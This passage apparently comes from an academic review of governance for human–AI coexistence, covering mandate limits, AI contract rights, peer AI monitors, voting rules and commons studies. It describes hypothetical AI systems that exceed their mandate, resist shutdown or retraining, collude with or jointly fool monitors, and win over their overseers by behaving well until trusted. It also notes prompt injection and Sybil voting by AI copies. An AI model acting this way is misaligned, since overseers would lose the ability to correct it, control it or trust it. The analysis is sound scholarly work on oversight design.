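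Limits on the system's mandate may also gradually weaken. Legislatures that see it perform well may lawfully give it one task after another. In an emergency, it may exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards because the intervention worked. Complex problems that cross jurisdictions also give it a reason to extend its reach in the name of coordination.

Much of Rost's verdict follows from his definition, because he applies tests from democratic theory to a system that he defines as beyond human understanding. He answers the charge of circularity by noting that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, but this shows only that they distinguish between human institutions. People have more room for control when the gap in capability is smaller, because they can often check an answer that they could not have found. For example, they can multiply two numbers to confirm that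 a computer has factored a third correctly. Rost suggests restricting a system beyond human understanding to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

### Trade between people and AI systems

Another approach is to give the stronger side something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs. They mean systems of roughly human ability, within wide margins, that plan ahead and have goals that partly conflict with people's. Their reason is human safety, so the argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious.

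The analysis begins with a game between two players, humans and AI systems. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, an attack includes shutting a system down or retraining it. Each player receives 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it receives 5,000 and the other receives nothing.

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. Both therefore attack, although both would be better off if neither did. Salib and Goldstein think current law encourages this outcome. AI systems are their developers' property, and a company has good reason to replace a system that spends resources on its own goals. The system then has reason to resist, and can expect the state to side with the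 company.

A right not to be switched off arbitrarily would not reliably help. Suppose that humans exploit AI systems that do not fight back, but grant them protections worth 1,500. Humans then receive 3,500, which is more than they get from mutual peace, and the AI systems receive 1,500, which is more than they get from mutual attack. This arrangement can hold, but it fails if a one-sided attack yields humans only 3,999 before they provide protections. AI systems need at least 1,000 to prefer compliance to war, which leaves humans with at most 2,999, less than they would get from mutual peace. The promise of protection is also hard to believe, because the protections reduce what humans receive, and humans may want to withdraw them later. Humans who expect AI systems to become stronger might also attack early.

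Contracts are different because they can benefit both sides. In a simple sale without enforceable contracts, buyer and seller each get 3 if both perform. If only one performs, that party gets 0 and the other gets 5. Neither therefore performs, and each gets 1. If a court makes the defaulting party pay damages and costs, so that each side gets 2 after a one-sided breach, both do better by performing. For example, people might offer an AI system computing power for its own projects in return for a medical treatment.

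Salib and Goldstein accept that no court could enforce an agreement between humanity and AI systems not to destroy each other, because the victim would not be there to sue. They rely instead on a long series of ordinary bargains, each small enough for a court to handle, and on the fact that an attack would end all future trade.

The deterrence formula gives a rough estimate of how much trade this takes. In the conflict game, a side that expects the other to hold back gains 2,000 by attacking. If its discount factor is 0.95, it prefers peace if trade is worth at least about 105 to it in each later period. A side that expects to be attacked, however, still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. In this simple calculation, trade makes peace possible without removing the danger of war. Shared expectations then matter, much as they do for Weingast's two groups of citizens. Salib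 and Goldstein also argue that law can help the players coordinate even if it cannot bind them.

It is more doubtful whether trade will continue as AI systems improve. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better at some tasks for a while, and to keep a comparative advantage after that. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 designs or inspect 50 machines, while a person can produce one design or inspect two machines. The AI system is better at both, but it must give up two designs to inspect a machine, while the person gives up only half a design. If the AI system gives the person one design per inspection, both gain. But the AI system gains only two designs from an hour of human work, and it could have produced those itself in 72 seconds.

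So comparative advantage can keep c above zero but tiny. If the AI system could gain more by taking the land and energy that the person uses, the prospect of further trade would not stop it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a system able to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people. They intend their argument for a middle range of ability, which they expect to be wide.

Some may worry that AI systems will use contracts and property to become powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that peaceful trade gives AI systems less reason to harm people, and that ownership makes punishment possible. An AI system that already expects its owner to shut it down has little to fear from further sanctions unless it has assets to lose. They compare AI systems to corporations, which already hold contract and property rights, and think political rights are probably unnecessary.

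This reply deals better with violence than with a peaceful loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues worry about an economy in which AI systems control a growing share of resources, and property rights might hasten that outcome. The comparison with corporations is also weakened by the fact that a corporation has so far needed people to run it. Finally, the two-player model treats humanity as one player, but AI systems could offer good terms to some people and leave others without allies, as the ruler does in Weingast's game.

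### AI systems that check one another

A polycentric order would have more than two actors. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The proposal is based on what these systems do, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans. It does not make them persons, and it leaves open whether they are conscious.

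Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think regulators rely too much on analogies, treating AI as a product in one law and as infrastructure or a platform in another. They would instead trace how five kinds of power move among the four actors: economic, epistemic (power over knowledge), narrative (power over how people understand events), authoritative and physical. They propose a federal, polycentric system of checks and balances, designed for liberal democracies with market economies.

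The list of powers can reveal influence that an organisation chart does not show. If officials decide who receives a benefit but always follow an AI system's ranking, the officials have the authority and the system has most of the epistemic power. It is less clear that AI systems are a separate centre. A company that can retrain or switch off its model controls it much as an employer controls a monitor who depends on it, so the company and the model may amount to one centre. If a ministry, its suppliers and the citizens who complain about it all consult the same model, their decisions may also be correlated, even though they are three different groups of actors.

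An AI system may be able to check another of similar capability that works too fast for people to follow. Such a peer could raise the chance of detecting a breach, and it could raise c by withholding services that a highly capable system still needs. Rost suggests that any workable government by superintelligent AI would probably need several systems that check one another. This could remove the single point of failure, though he leaves the arrangement for separate study.

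The systems might collude, since they could gain more by cooperating with an offender than by reporting it. Suppose again that a breach yields 3, that any monitor can expose it alone, and that each wants 1 to stay silent. The offender keeps 2 if it has to silence one monitor, but nothing if it has to silence three. This protection assumes that the monitors have separate interests. Salib and Goldstein observe that many copies of one system are best described as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. The offender might then need only one agreement, or none if the copies already want the breach to succeed.

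Monitors can also fail together without colluding. Suppose each of five monitors misses 10 per cent of breaches. If their errors are independent, all five miss about one breach in 100,000. If 2 per cent of breaches exploit a weakness that all five share, all five miss at least 2 per cent, which is at least 2,000 times as many. Adding more monitors with the same weakness does not reduce this below 2 per cent. An institution would do better to choose monitors from different developers and test whether they make the same mistakes, because models with different names may have learned from much of the same data.

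Even if AI systems restrain one another, people may not benefit. The systems could respect one another's limits while disregarding human interests, much as the free and slave states of the US respected one another's limits while disregarding the interests of enslaved people. To avoid depending on the systems' goodwill, people would need powers of their own, such as opening an inquiry or dismissing a monitor, and enough understanding to know when to use them.

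### A mathematical model of coexistence

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, offers a mathematical case for governance. One result is that stronger governance enlarges the region in which the model guarantees stable coexistence. The model contains many variables, including people's physical viability, trust, social legitimacy and the development of AI systems. A version with a single variable x shows where the result comes from:

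rate of change of x = b − a·x − v·x³, where a = q + γG + λK − δM.

Here b is outside support, q is self-regulation, G is governance, K is conflict and M is mutual benefit. The coefficients γ, λ and δ are weights, and the term v·x³ prevents runaway growth. If a is positive, x has a single resting point and moves towards it from any starting value. If a is negative, where x settles may depend on its starting value. With q = 1, δM = 1.5 and no conflict, adding governance with γG = 1 raises a from −0.5 to 0.5. The full model replaces most of these numbers with matrices. A sufficient condition for stability is then that the smallest eigenvalue of the combined stabilising terms exceeds the largest eigenvalue of δM.

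Governance helps in the model because Chakraborty enters it with a plus sign, as a force that pulls the variables back. The assumption is legitimate, but the proof does not show that any actual regulator has this effect. Conflict also enters with a plus sign, so by the same algebra more conflict makes the condition easier to satisfy, while more mutual benefit makes it harder. This happens because all the variables move to increase one shared objective, which penalises conflict. Unlike the ruler in Weingast's game, nobody in the model gains from a breach at another's expense.

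A system can also be stable in this sense and still have a poor outcome. Chakraborty defines any resting point as a coexistence equilibrium. If b is 1 and v is negligible, x settles at 1/a. Raising a from 0.5 to 2 then makes the system more firmly stable but lowers the resting level of x from 2 to 0.5.

Chakraborty also simulated a simpler set of equations from 1,225 starting points, varying the initial levels of AI development and governance. The system reached coexistence from 52.5 per cent of them, domination by AI from 40.5 per cent, and a state of low benefit from the remaining 7 per cent. High initial AI development was the main reason the system failed to reach coexistence. These percentages are shares of a grid of starting points, not estimates of how likely each future is. Because the outcome depended on the starting point, the simulations do not meet the conditions under which the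 theorem guarantees a single outcome.

In Chakraborty's model, removing governance lowered an index of coexistence from 0.991 to 0.320, and making governance excessive lowered it to 0.352. Excessive governance prevented domination, but it suppressed AI development, and under it the system took 85 time units to recover from a shock to governance itself. Chakraborty acknowledges that the model uses no empirical data and does not yet capture strategic adaptation or hidden information. An AI system in the model therefore cannot conceal a breach or win over its regulator, however capable it becomes.

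## Theory: procedural representation and the weighing of votes

People can overrule an AI system or dismiss a monitor only if some procedure gives them a say in the decision. The same procedure has to determine whether AI systems also get a say, and how much weight each participant has.

### Forms and grounds of representation

Suppose a harbour board allots berths to shipping firms and fishing boats, and wants to change its booking rules. At a minimum, it can give the fishermen notice of the change before it takes effect. A hearing lets them respond while the board can still alter the proposal. If the board must also explain its decision, a bad explanation gives them something to challenge. A right of appeal lets them take the decision to another body that can overturn it. A vote gives them a share in the decision, and a veto lets them stop it on their own.

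This order of strength is approximate. An appeal to a court that often overturns the board may be worth more than one vote in a thousand. A veto only preserves the existing rules, so it does little for someone those rules already harm. The weaker rights also support the stronger ones, since nobody can appeal a decision they have not heard about.

People may claim a say in a decision because it affects or binds them, because they know something useful, or because they could disrupt the outcome. Often they have one of these grounds without the others. The harbour's rules bind the crew of a yacht that visits for one night, and the noise of loading affects residents who never use a berth. A pilot who knows the currents has a good claim to a hearing, but her knowledge does not obviously justify giving her more votes than the fishermen. Dockers who can close the port may win a veto whatever the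 board thinks of their case. Granting it may be prudent, but if the board rewards every threat, it will probably receive more.

An AI agent that books berths for a shipping firm may have useful knowledge and may be able to disrupt the port. The rules bind it in a sense, although the firm pays any fine. It is much more controversial whether the agent has interests of its own that a decision could affect. Knowledge is the easiest ground to apply to AI systems, because the board can listen to an agent that predicts congestion well without deciding whether it has interests.

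### Why one agent, one vote fails

One person, one vote works partly because people reproduce slowly, so no group can quickly gain votes by having children. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers what would happen if some voters were digital minds, meaning machines with conscious experiences, desires and the capacity to make their own decisions. Such minds could outnumber people well within a human lifetime. Ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including over welfare payments and property rights.

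The number of copies may also depend on who can pay for them. Suppose that 600 people in a town oppose a proposal and 400 support it. A supporter who can pay for 201 voting copies of an AI system wins by 601 to 600, and needs to run the copies only until the polls close. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) point out in *Artificial Persons* that artificial persons, if they ever exist, could also merge their duplicates back into one. The size of the electorate would then depend on when officials counted it.

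Counting AI voters is an unsolved problem. In a Sybil attack, one operator poses as many independent participants. Systems for people can guard against this by checking biometric data or social connections, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which concerns AI agents on blockchains, observes that neither method works for software. It suggests identifying agents by a fingerprint of the model, a statement from the operator or a deposit, and finds that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. But two unrelated firms may use the same model, operators may lie, and a deposit makes extra votes expensive without stopping the rich from buying them.

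Copies can also abuse weaker rights, for instance by sending the harbour board ten thousand objections overnight. The board can handle this by answering each distinct argument once, however many agents repeat it. Votes are harder to protect because they have an effect only by being counted.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If someone with one vote made 99 copies, each of the hundred would have a hundredth of a vote. They test the rule's fairness by asking whether people would accept it for themselves if they could duplicate at will, and they expect that human societies would adopt something like it. The rule removes the advantage of exact copying, but it is less clear how it would apply to a new model that a company trained from scratch to support the same cause. In the later *Propositions Concerning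 Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue more generally that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

### Four ways to allocate votes

The simplest remedy is to give votes only to human principals. A person with a thousand agents would have one vote, like a person with none, though the agents might help her decide how to use it. The City of London's local elections show how organisations can take part under a similar rule. Businesses with premises in the City appoint people to vote, and the number they can appoint grows more slowly than their workforce. A firm with 500 workers can appoint 19 voters, while one with 5,000 can appoint 109. However, the copying problem would return if the law counted AI agents as workers.

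Agents that vote or deliberate on people's behalf must also represent them accurately. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) treats this as a condition for using such agents, and tests whether they can infer people's preferences on proposals those people have not evaluated. It also studies prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that changes what an agent does. A single text could sway many voters' agents at once. People may also want to speak for themselves. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 participants helped to allocate a budget for AI safety. They preferred being represented by an agent among other agents to giving their views to a single AI system, but preferred taking part in the discussion directly to both.

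A second remedy is to fix the number of seats for each class of participant. The harbour board might have five seats for boat owners, three for residents and one for AI systems, and making more copies of an AI system would not add seats. The European Parliament fixes seats by country under a principle called degressive proportionality, which gives larger countries more seats but fewer per inhabitant. No country has fewer than six seats or more than 96. Each of Malta's six members represents roughly 90,000 people, while each of Germany's 96 represents about 870,000. A ceiling limits what a class can gain by growing, but participants can still compete within the class, and the operator with the most copies might take the only AI seat.

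Separate chambers go further, because a proposal must win a majority in each. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote, gets a similar effect inside one body. Most of its decisions need the support of 55 per cent of member states, containing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A proposal therefore cannot pass with the support of only many small states or a few large ones. Three large states also cannot block a proposal on grounds of population by themselves, because at least four states must oppose it.

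If people and AI systems had separate chambers, copies of an AI system could never outvote the human chamber, but they could block everything it wanted. A developer that supplied most of the AI members could in effect veto human legislation. A less risky version would let the AI chamber delay a proposal and require a reply to its objections, much as the British House of Lords can delay most bills but cannot stop them permanently.

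The fourth remedy is to appoint guardians for beings or things that may have interests but cannot safely vote. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. Two people act and speak for it, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the government. The number of guardians does not depend on the river's flow, and copying an AI system would likewise not add guardians. The two parties that nominate the river's guardians also have different interests. If an AI developer alone chose and paid the guardian of its own models, the guardian would be as dependent as the judges Madison worried about. A guardian of AI systems would also have a harder task than the river's guardians, because people can measure whether a river is clean but do not know what would count as harm to a language model, or whether anything would.

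### Voting weight and voting power

A member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power to change the result. The American lawyer John Banzhaf showed in 1965 that three of the six members of a county board in Nassau County, New York, could never change the result with their votes. The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose without that member. Each member's score is its count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

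In a hypothetical council, A has 4 votes, B has 3, C has 2 and D has 1. A proposal needs 6 of the 10 votes to pass.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | A, B |
| A, C | 6 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 9 | A |
| A, B, D | 8 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 7 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 6 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 10 | None |

A holds five of the twelve critical positions, B and C hold three each, and D holds one, so their shares of power are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B has one more vote than C but the same share of power.

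If the seats of B and C are filled by AI agents that run on the same model and always vote together, they form a bloc with 5 votes. The only winning coalitions are the bloc with A, the bloc with D, and all three together. The bloc is critical in every winning coalition, while A and D are critical in one each. The joint share of B and C rises from 1/2 to 3/5. A's share falls from 5/12 to 1/5, the same as D's, although A has four times as many votes as D.

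Because A and D have only 5 votes between them, the bloc has also gained a veto, which no member had before. Nobody changed the weights or the quota, so a reader of the council's rules would not notice that anything had happened.

The council could respond by capping the bloc at 4 votes and lowering the quota to 5 out of the new total of 9. Any two of the three could then pass a proposal, and each would have a third of the power. To do this, the council would have to know which seats depend on the same model. It could require operators to disclose this and put the same hypothetical cases to every agent to see how often they agree. Real agents would probably agree often but not always, so the council would have to decide how much agreement makes a bloc. People with similar views also vote together, so agreement alone is poor evidence of a shared model.

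### Consent and appeal in self-governing systems

A fair vote count is only of limited help to people who never agreed to belong to a group and cannot leave it. In *Self-governing systems*, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025) study groups of people and AI components that make, apply and change their own rules without an outside authority. In one example, an AI energy monitor in a shared office would turn off the lights and heating, while the people working there want to see and keep warm. Pitt and colleagues focus on what people should be able to expect in such a system, and expressly leave aside AI personhood and robot rights.

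They argue that joining must be voluntary and that consent must be informed, meaningful and revocable. Members should understand what they are committing to and what they can expect of others, take an active part and get something in return, and be able to withdraw at will. By this standard, office workers who would lose their jobs if they rejected the energy monitor have not really consented to it, even if someone explained it well.

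The rules should also cover who may join, how members can change the rules, and how the group monitors compliance and resolves disputes. Pitt and colleagues want compliance records that nobody can later repudiate, and disciplinary procedures that allow an appeal. They observe that automatic termination for non-compliance would not affect an AI system as it would a person. An AI agent may therefore not need an appeal for its own sake, but there may still be a reason to let its principal appeal, since the principal loses the agent's services.

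An AI component may also act for someone outside the group. If the landlord configured the energy monitor, workers who bargain with it are in effect bargaining with the landlord, who is unaffected by the cold. Formal equality among the people in the group may not be enough either. Pitt and colleagues cite a study of participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. A minority with more education, time and contacts could dominate that process. AI assistance might make complicated procedures easier for everyone else, but Pitt and colleagues also warn that people tend to defer to a machine they regard as more intelligent.

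Another difficulty is that the first members of any group decide who else can join. People would decide whether AI systems could take part in decisions about the constitution, including decisions about membership. Pitt and colleagues hold that human values take priority as long as AI systems are not persons. They leave unclear what role AI should have in constitutional choice, and think that its intervention there might be unsafe. They offer design requirements and open questions, but do not test whether a mixed group that met the requirements would last.

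### Giving affected people control over an agent's computing power

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which people affected by a deployed AI agent decide whether it may run and how much computing power it gets. Only verified, distinct humans take part. In each period, they can contribute a special currency to authorise the agent or to halt it. The agent has none of this currency and no vote.

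The mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the result:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

In an example from Chandra and colleagues, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters' total is (5 × √4)² = 100, while the objector's is (√36)² = 36. The supporters win by 64 because there are more of them, even though they contributed only 20 altogether.

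The agent may start only if the margin reaches a threshold, and it may continue as long as the margin stays above a second threshold, which can be lower. Suppose the thresholds are 50 and 20. With a margin of 64, the agent starts. If one supporter drops out in the next period, the supporters' total falls to 64 and the margin to 28, so the agent keeps running although it could not have started. If another drops out, the margin falls to zero and the agent stops. The gap between the thresholds prevents small changes in support from switching the agent on and off. The supporters' total must also reach a minimum, so that a handful of people cannot authorise an agent just because nobody objected.

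A larger margin gives the agent more computing power, up to a safety ceiling that no contribution can raise. The decision is issued as a signed licence that states how much computing the agent may use and until when. The chip checks the licence itself and stops when the budget or the time runs out, so a vote to halt needs no separate enforcer, unlike a resolution that a company could ignore. But Chandra and colleagues recognise that whoever holds the key that signs the licences controls the agent. They suggest dividing the key among representatives of the participants, or giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent. The people who certify the safety ceiling have similar power, since their refusal overrides any amount of support.

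The company that deploys the agent posts a bond. If a review that people can challenge finds that the agent caused harm, the company forfeits the bond to those harmed. In return, the company's liability is capped at the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits. The cap gives the company a reason to accept the scheme, although Chandra and colleagues expect the scheme would mostly need a legal mandate or a cooperative whose members want collective control.

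Some details of the mechanism seem unfair to objectors. Only people who paid to oppose the agent can receive compensation, so someone who did not foresee the harm gets nothing. If the agent runs, both sides' contributions fund its operation and oversight, so objectors help pay for what they opposed. The square roots reduce the influence of wealth but do not remove it.

The calculation depends on verifying that each participant is a distinct person. If the objector in the example could pose as nine people who contributed 4 each, the total against the agent would be (9 × 2)² = 324, and the same 36 units would easily defeat the five supporters. Because the mechanism rewards breadth of support, false identities are even more valuable here than in an ordinary poll. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents people from using them.

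Chandra and colleagues limit the proposal to agents with an identifiable community, reversible effects and verifiable outcomes. An agent that allocates electricity in a city's grid fits these conditions well. General-purpose chatbots are excluded because they have no bounded community, and weapons because a mistake may be irreversible. Even a suitable agent might win over the people who are supposed to control it, by persuading them directly or by behaving well until they trust it. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem. Basing compensation on verified outcomes rather than opinion limits the damage but does not solve the problem. Their other results are mathematical proofs about idealised participants, and the main one assumes that everyone knows what the agent is worth to everyone else. They report no trial with real people.

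### Whether only people should have a vote

The proposals of Pitt and colleagues and of Chandra and colleagues keep authority with people, for good reasons. A developer shapes what its models prefer, so giving the models votes could give the developer extra votes. If giving AI systems votes proved to be a mistake, it might also be hard to reverse, because they could vote against losing them. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. It also warns that comparing AI systems with oppressed people may trivialise the achievement of human rights and overlook the difference between sentience and its simulation.

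Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject the idea that personhood depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who defined a person as someone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, roughly a view of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that an AI system could in principle have both without feeling anything, and that a state would insult its citizens if it tested their inner experience before granting them rights. They do not think current systems qualify, or that future ones will unless developers deliberately build them to. They also do not want to extend human rights unchanged to artificial persons, since beings that can split and merge would have different needs and claims.

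*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses an imagined AI system called Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. Emma is subject to laws and social rules but cannot vote, own property or make contracts. The company that created her does not even let her form political views, in case they annoy its customers. The paper argues that this plausibly wrongs Emma, because a rational agent with her capacities has a strong interest in having a say over the arrangements that govern her. The argument is persuasive for a mind as human as Emma's, but it gives much less guidance about a language model, whose resemblance to a person may be limited to what it writes.

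Excluding capable agents could also be unstable. Alberts and colleagues argued that in human democracies, every party able to disrupt the constitution needs an incentive not to. If so, the same would apply to AI systems with that power. Bostrom and Shulman note that, on views that base morality on a hypothetical contract, such systems may deserve more weight because they can greatly help or harm people. But weighting claims by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right", as Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge in their earlier paper, and it offers little to a vulnerable being that can't threaten anyone. There are also possible incentives other than a vote. Salib and Goldstein hoped that contracts and property would be enough.

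Shulman and Bostrom take the danger of human privilege seriously, because people have often defended similar privileges over other human groups and over animals that later generations condemned. One might justify favouring humans by saying that communities may put their own members first, but an AI system that has worked for years as an administrator or assistant may be more closely involved in a community than a human stranger abroad. But a rule that counted every digital mind equally could leave humans permanently outvoted.

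Equal moral status does not require equal votes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies made through illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin, so that nobody gains by making them. They also propose preserving the states of early AI systems so that people can later compensate them for restrictions that safety required. For now, the case for reserving votes for people seems stronger, since nobody can reliably count AI voters and even Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not regard current systems as persons. This is no reason to deny AI systems a hearing when they have useful information, or a guardian if there is serious evidence that they have interests.

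The systems' own statements would not settle the matter. Bostrom and Shulman caution that engineered consent is an unreliable safeguard. A developer could train a model to say it is content without a vote, or to demand one, so a guardian would need access to the training records as well as to the model.

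## Field studies and histories: commons, police services, federations and the European Union

Farmers, towns and national governments have lived with overlapping authorities for centuries, and studies of them can test some of the models' assumptions. But the participants in these studies are hard to copy and mostly stay where they are, so a result may depend on a condition that AI agents do not meet, such as a lasting identity or difficulty in leaving.

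### An irrigation system that lasted and a forest in trouble

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared communities that manage common-pool resources, such as forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. It is hard to keep people from using such a resource, and whatever one person takes is gone for the others. Many scholars had assumed that users could not organise themselves to prevent overuse, and recommended government or private ownership. Ostrom found communities that had kept their resources productive for a long time under very different rules, and proposed eight design principles that their arrangements shared.

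The acequias of the Taos Valley in New Mexico illustrate the principles. An acequia is an irrigation ditch, and also the association of farmers who share it. The first principle is clear boundaries, which here settle whose land the ditch serves. The second is that rules suit local conditions and members benefit in proportion to what they contribute. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) reports that when water is plentiful, Taos farmers receive water and owe work in proportion to the land they own. In a drought they switch to a rule that gives every member enough to survive.

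The third principle is that most people who live under the rules can help to change them, which acequia members do through meetings and elected officers. The fourth is monitoring, which takes little effort in Taos because farmers irrigate adjoining sections in turn, so neighbours can see who is taking water. The fifth is graduated sanctions, which start mild and become harsher for more serious or repeated offences. The sixth is quick and cheap ways to resolve conflicts. Acequia communities have taken disputes to outside courts under several national regimes, and some agreements from more than a century ago still determine how they share water.

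The last two principles concern the wider system. Outside governments should not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions. New Mexico law, for example, recognises acequias as public bodies. Governance should also have nested layers, so each ditch runs its own affairs while a larger body handles matters that affect the whole valley.

Management of the forest at Dhulikhel in Nepal violated several of these principles. The municipality banned all harvesting of forest products, although villagers had customarily collected fallen twigs for firewood and leaf litter for their animals' bedding. Local authorities also paid the forest guards, and the villagers had no part in supervising them. Compliance was poor, and overextraction was becoming a problem by the end of the study. At Jylachitti, another forest in the same hills, users hired two guards, paid them with contributions from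 every member household, and checked their work.

At Chilika Lake in India, people who had not traditionally fished began to compete with the established fishing communities in the 1990s. The two sides had no workable way to settle their disputes, and four community members were shot in the violence of 1999.

The Taos rules work partly because a farmer cannot move his land to another ditch, and his neighbours will remember next spring who failed to help clean this one. AI agents by nature have no lasting identity and can leave an arrangement easily. A registry could partly make up for this by recording agents' breaches and debts against their operators, although this fails if operators can cheaply set up new companies.

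### Testing the principles on 91 studies

Cox and colleagues found 91 studies published after Ostrom's book that evaluated the principles, whether or not the studies mentioned them by name. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). Two people scored every study, and where they disagreed, the lower score counted. The average was 3.73. The 46 detailed case studies averaged 3.85, while the nine abstract studies, which argued mainly from theory, averaged 2.33.

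The more informative test used 77 cases. For each case, Cox and colleagues recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles in two and left a field blank if the original study lacked the information or was too ambiguous. A case supports a principle if the principle was present and management succeeded, or if the principle was absent and management failed.

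| Principle | Supporting cases | Opposing cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 53 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 29 | 13 | 2.2 |
| Rules suited to local conditions | 25 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 20 | 2 | 10.0 |
| Users can help change the rules | 36 | 13 | 2.8 |
| Monitors are present | 50 | 13 | 3.8 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 | 11.7 |
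| Graduated sanctions | 25 | 11 | 2.3 |
| Cheap, quick conflict resolution | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Government respects the right to organise | 35 | 16 | 2.2 |
| Nested layers of governance | 34 | 17 | 2.0 |

Accountable monitors had the best record. Of the 28 cases with them, 27 succeeded, compared with two of the ten without them. Simply having monitors was less reliable, since ten of the 42 cases with monitors failed. A monitor that a company appoints to watch its own AI agents is therefore more like the guards at Dhulikhel than those at Jylachitti.

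Nesting, the principle closest to polycentric governance, had the weakest support. Management succeeded in 27 of the 40 cases with nested layers and in four of the 11 without them. Nesting was the only principle whose association with success was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, though it was significant at 10 per cent. This is modest evidence that layers help, and it does not show how many layers there should be or how they should share power.

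The test also cannot separate the principles from one another, because Cox and colleagues had too much missing information to analyse them together and so analysed each one alone. If communities that trust each other tend to both appoint accountable monitors and share costs fairly, trust might explain much of the success. Many of the cases had only one coder, who often followed what the original researchers had said. Cox and both colleagues worked at Indiana University, as did Ostrom, who gave them feedback on the paper.

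The condition of a resource can also affect how closely people monitor it. One study in the Indian Himalaya found that forests were in better condition where villages employed guards for more months. Another, of 95 forests in India, found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in poor condition. A survey of AI marketplaces might likewise find the most monitors in those with the most fraud, even if the monitors were reducing it.

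AI agents seem most likely to meet the condition of easy monitoring, because software can record every message and payment. But people need access to that record and have to understand it, which is harder than looking at a neighbour's field. If an agent takes thousands of actions an hour, the difficulty shifts from observing the actions to interpreting them, and the users may have to rely on another AI system.

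A more basic objection is that the principles describe successful communities without explaining why those communities could adopt such rules. Cox and colleagues cite Singleton and Taylor, who think the underlying cause is a "community of mutually vulnerable actors". Several studies fit this idea, finding that cooperation often weakened when markets gave local people other sources of income and made them less dependent on the shared resource, as the invented deterrence example would predict. AI agents that can get computing power and customers elsewhere are not vulnerable to other users in the way irrigators are to one another.

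Cox and colleagues accept that the principles are incomplete and suggest that following them makes success more likely but does not guarantee it. They did not test large systems and are unsure whether the principles apply at other scales. Some critics also reject fixed boundaries. In the African Sahel, herding groups have long kept overlapping, jointly managed zones and negotiated access case by case. That flexibility suits AI agents that meet only briefly, but the herders know whom they are negotiating with, and such agents may not.

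### Small and large police departments

Cities offered a more direct comparison between one large centre and several small ones. American reform commissions in the 1960s and 1970s wanted to merge or abolish small police departments, and one recommended eliminating all those with fewer than ten full-time officers. Elinor Ostrom, in *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform*, objected that the commissions had hardly any evidence. One task force mainly listed how many full-time and part-time officers various departments employed, which does not show how well they policed.

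*Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) describes a series of comparisons that began in Indianapolis in 1970. Three small independent towns, Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence, lay next to the area served by the Indianapolis police. Each had 12,000 to 16,000 inhabitants and 18 to 25 officers, while the Indianapolis department had more than 1,100 officers for nearly 500,000 people. The researchers paired each town with an adjacent city neighbourhood of similar housing, income and living conditions. All six were white, middle-class areas of single-family houses.

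The researchers then surveyed residents instead of relying on police records, because departments record crimes differently. They asked about experiences, such as whether residents had been victims of crime, whether the police had helped them, how fast officers came and whether they followed up. They also asked what residents thought of the quality of the police, their relations with the community and the trend in crime. The large department did no better than the small ones on any indicator. The residents it served reported more crime, less help and slower responses, and were less likely to rate the police as outstanding.

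The small departments were not clearly cheaper. Indianapolis spent $21.33 per head on police across the city, but the researchers estimated that only about $10.72 per head went to the three neighbourhoods in the study. The towns spent $12.76 per head, about 19 per cent more than that estimate, and seemed to provide a better service. They also spent a larger share on patrols, while the city spent more on detectives and supervisors.

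Colleagues found much the same pattern of service in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Police stopped residents at nearly the same rate in each matched pair, which is evidence against the suspicion that small departments win approval by going easy on local drivers. Around Chicago, the researchers compared two poor Black villages with similar city neighbourhoods. The city spent about 14 times as much per head on policing, but its residents reported no better experiences and gave somewhat lower ratings.

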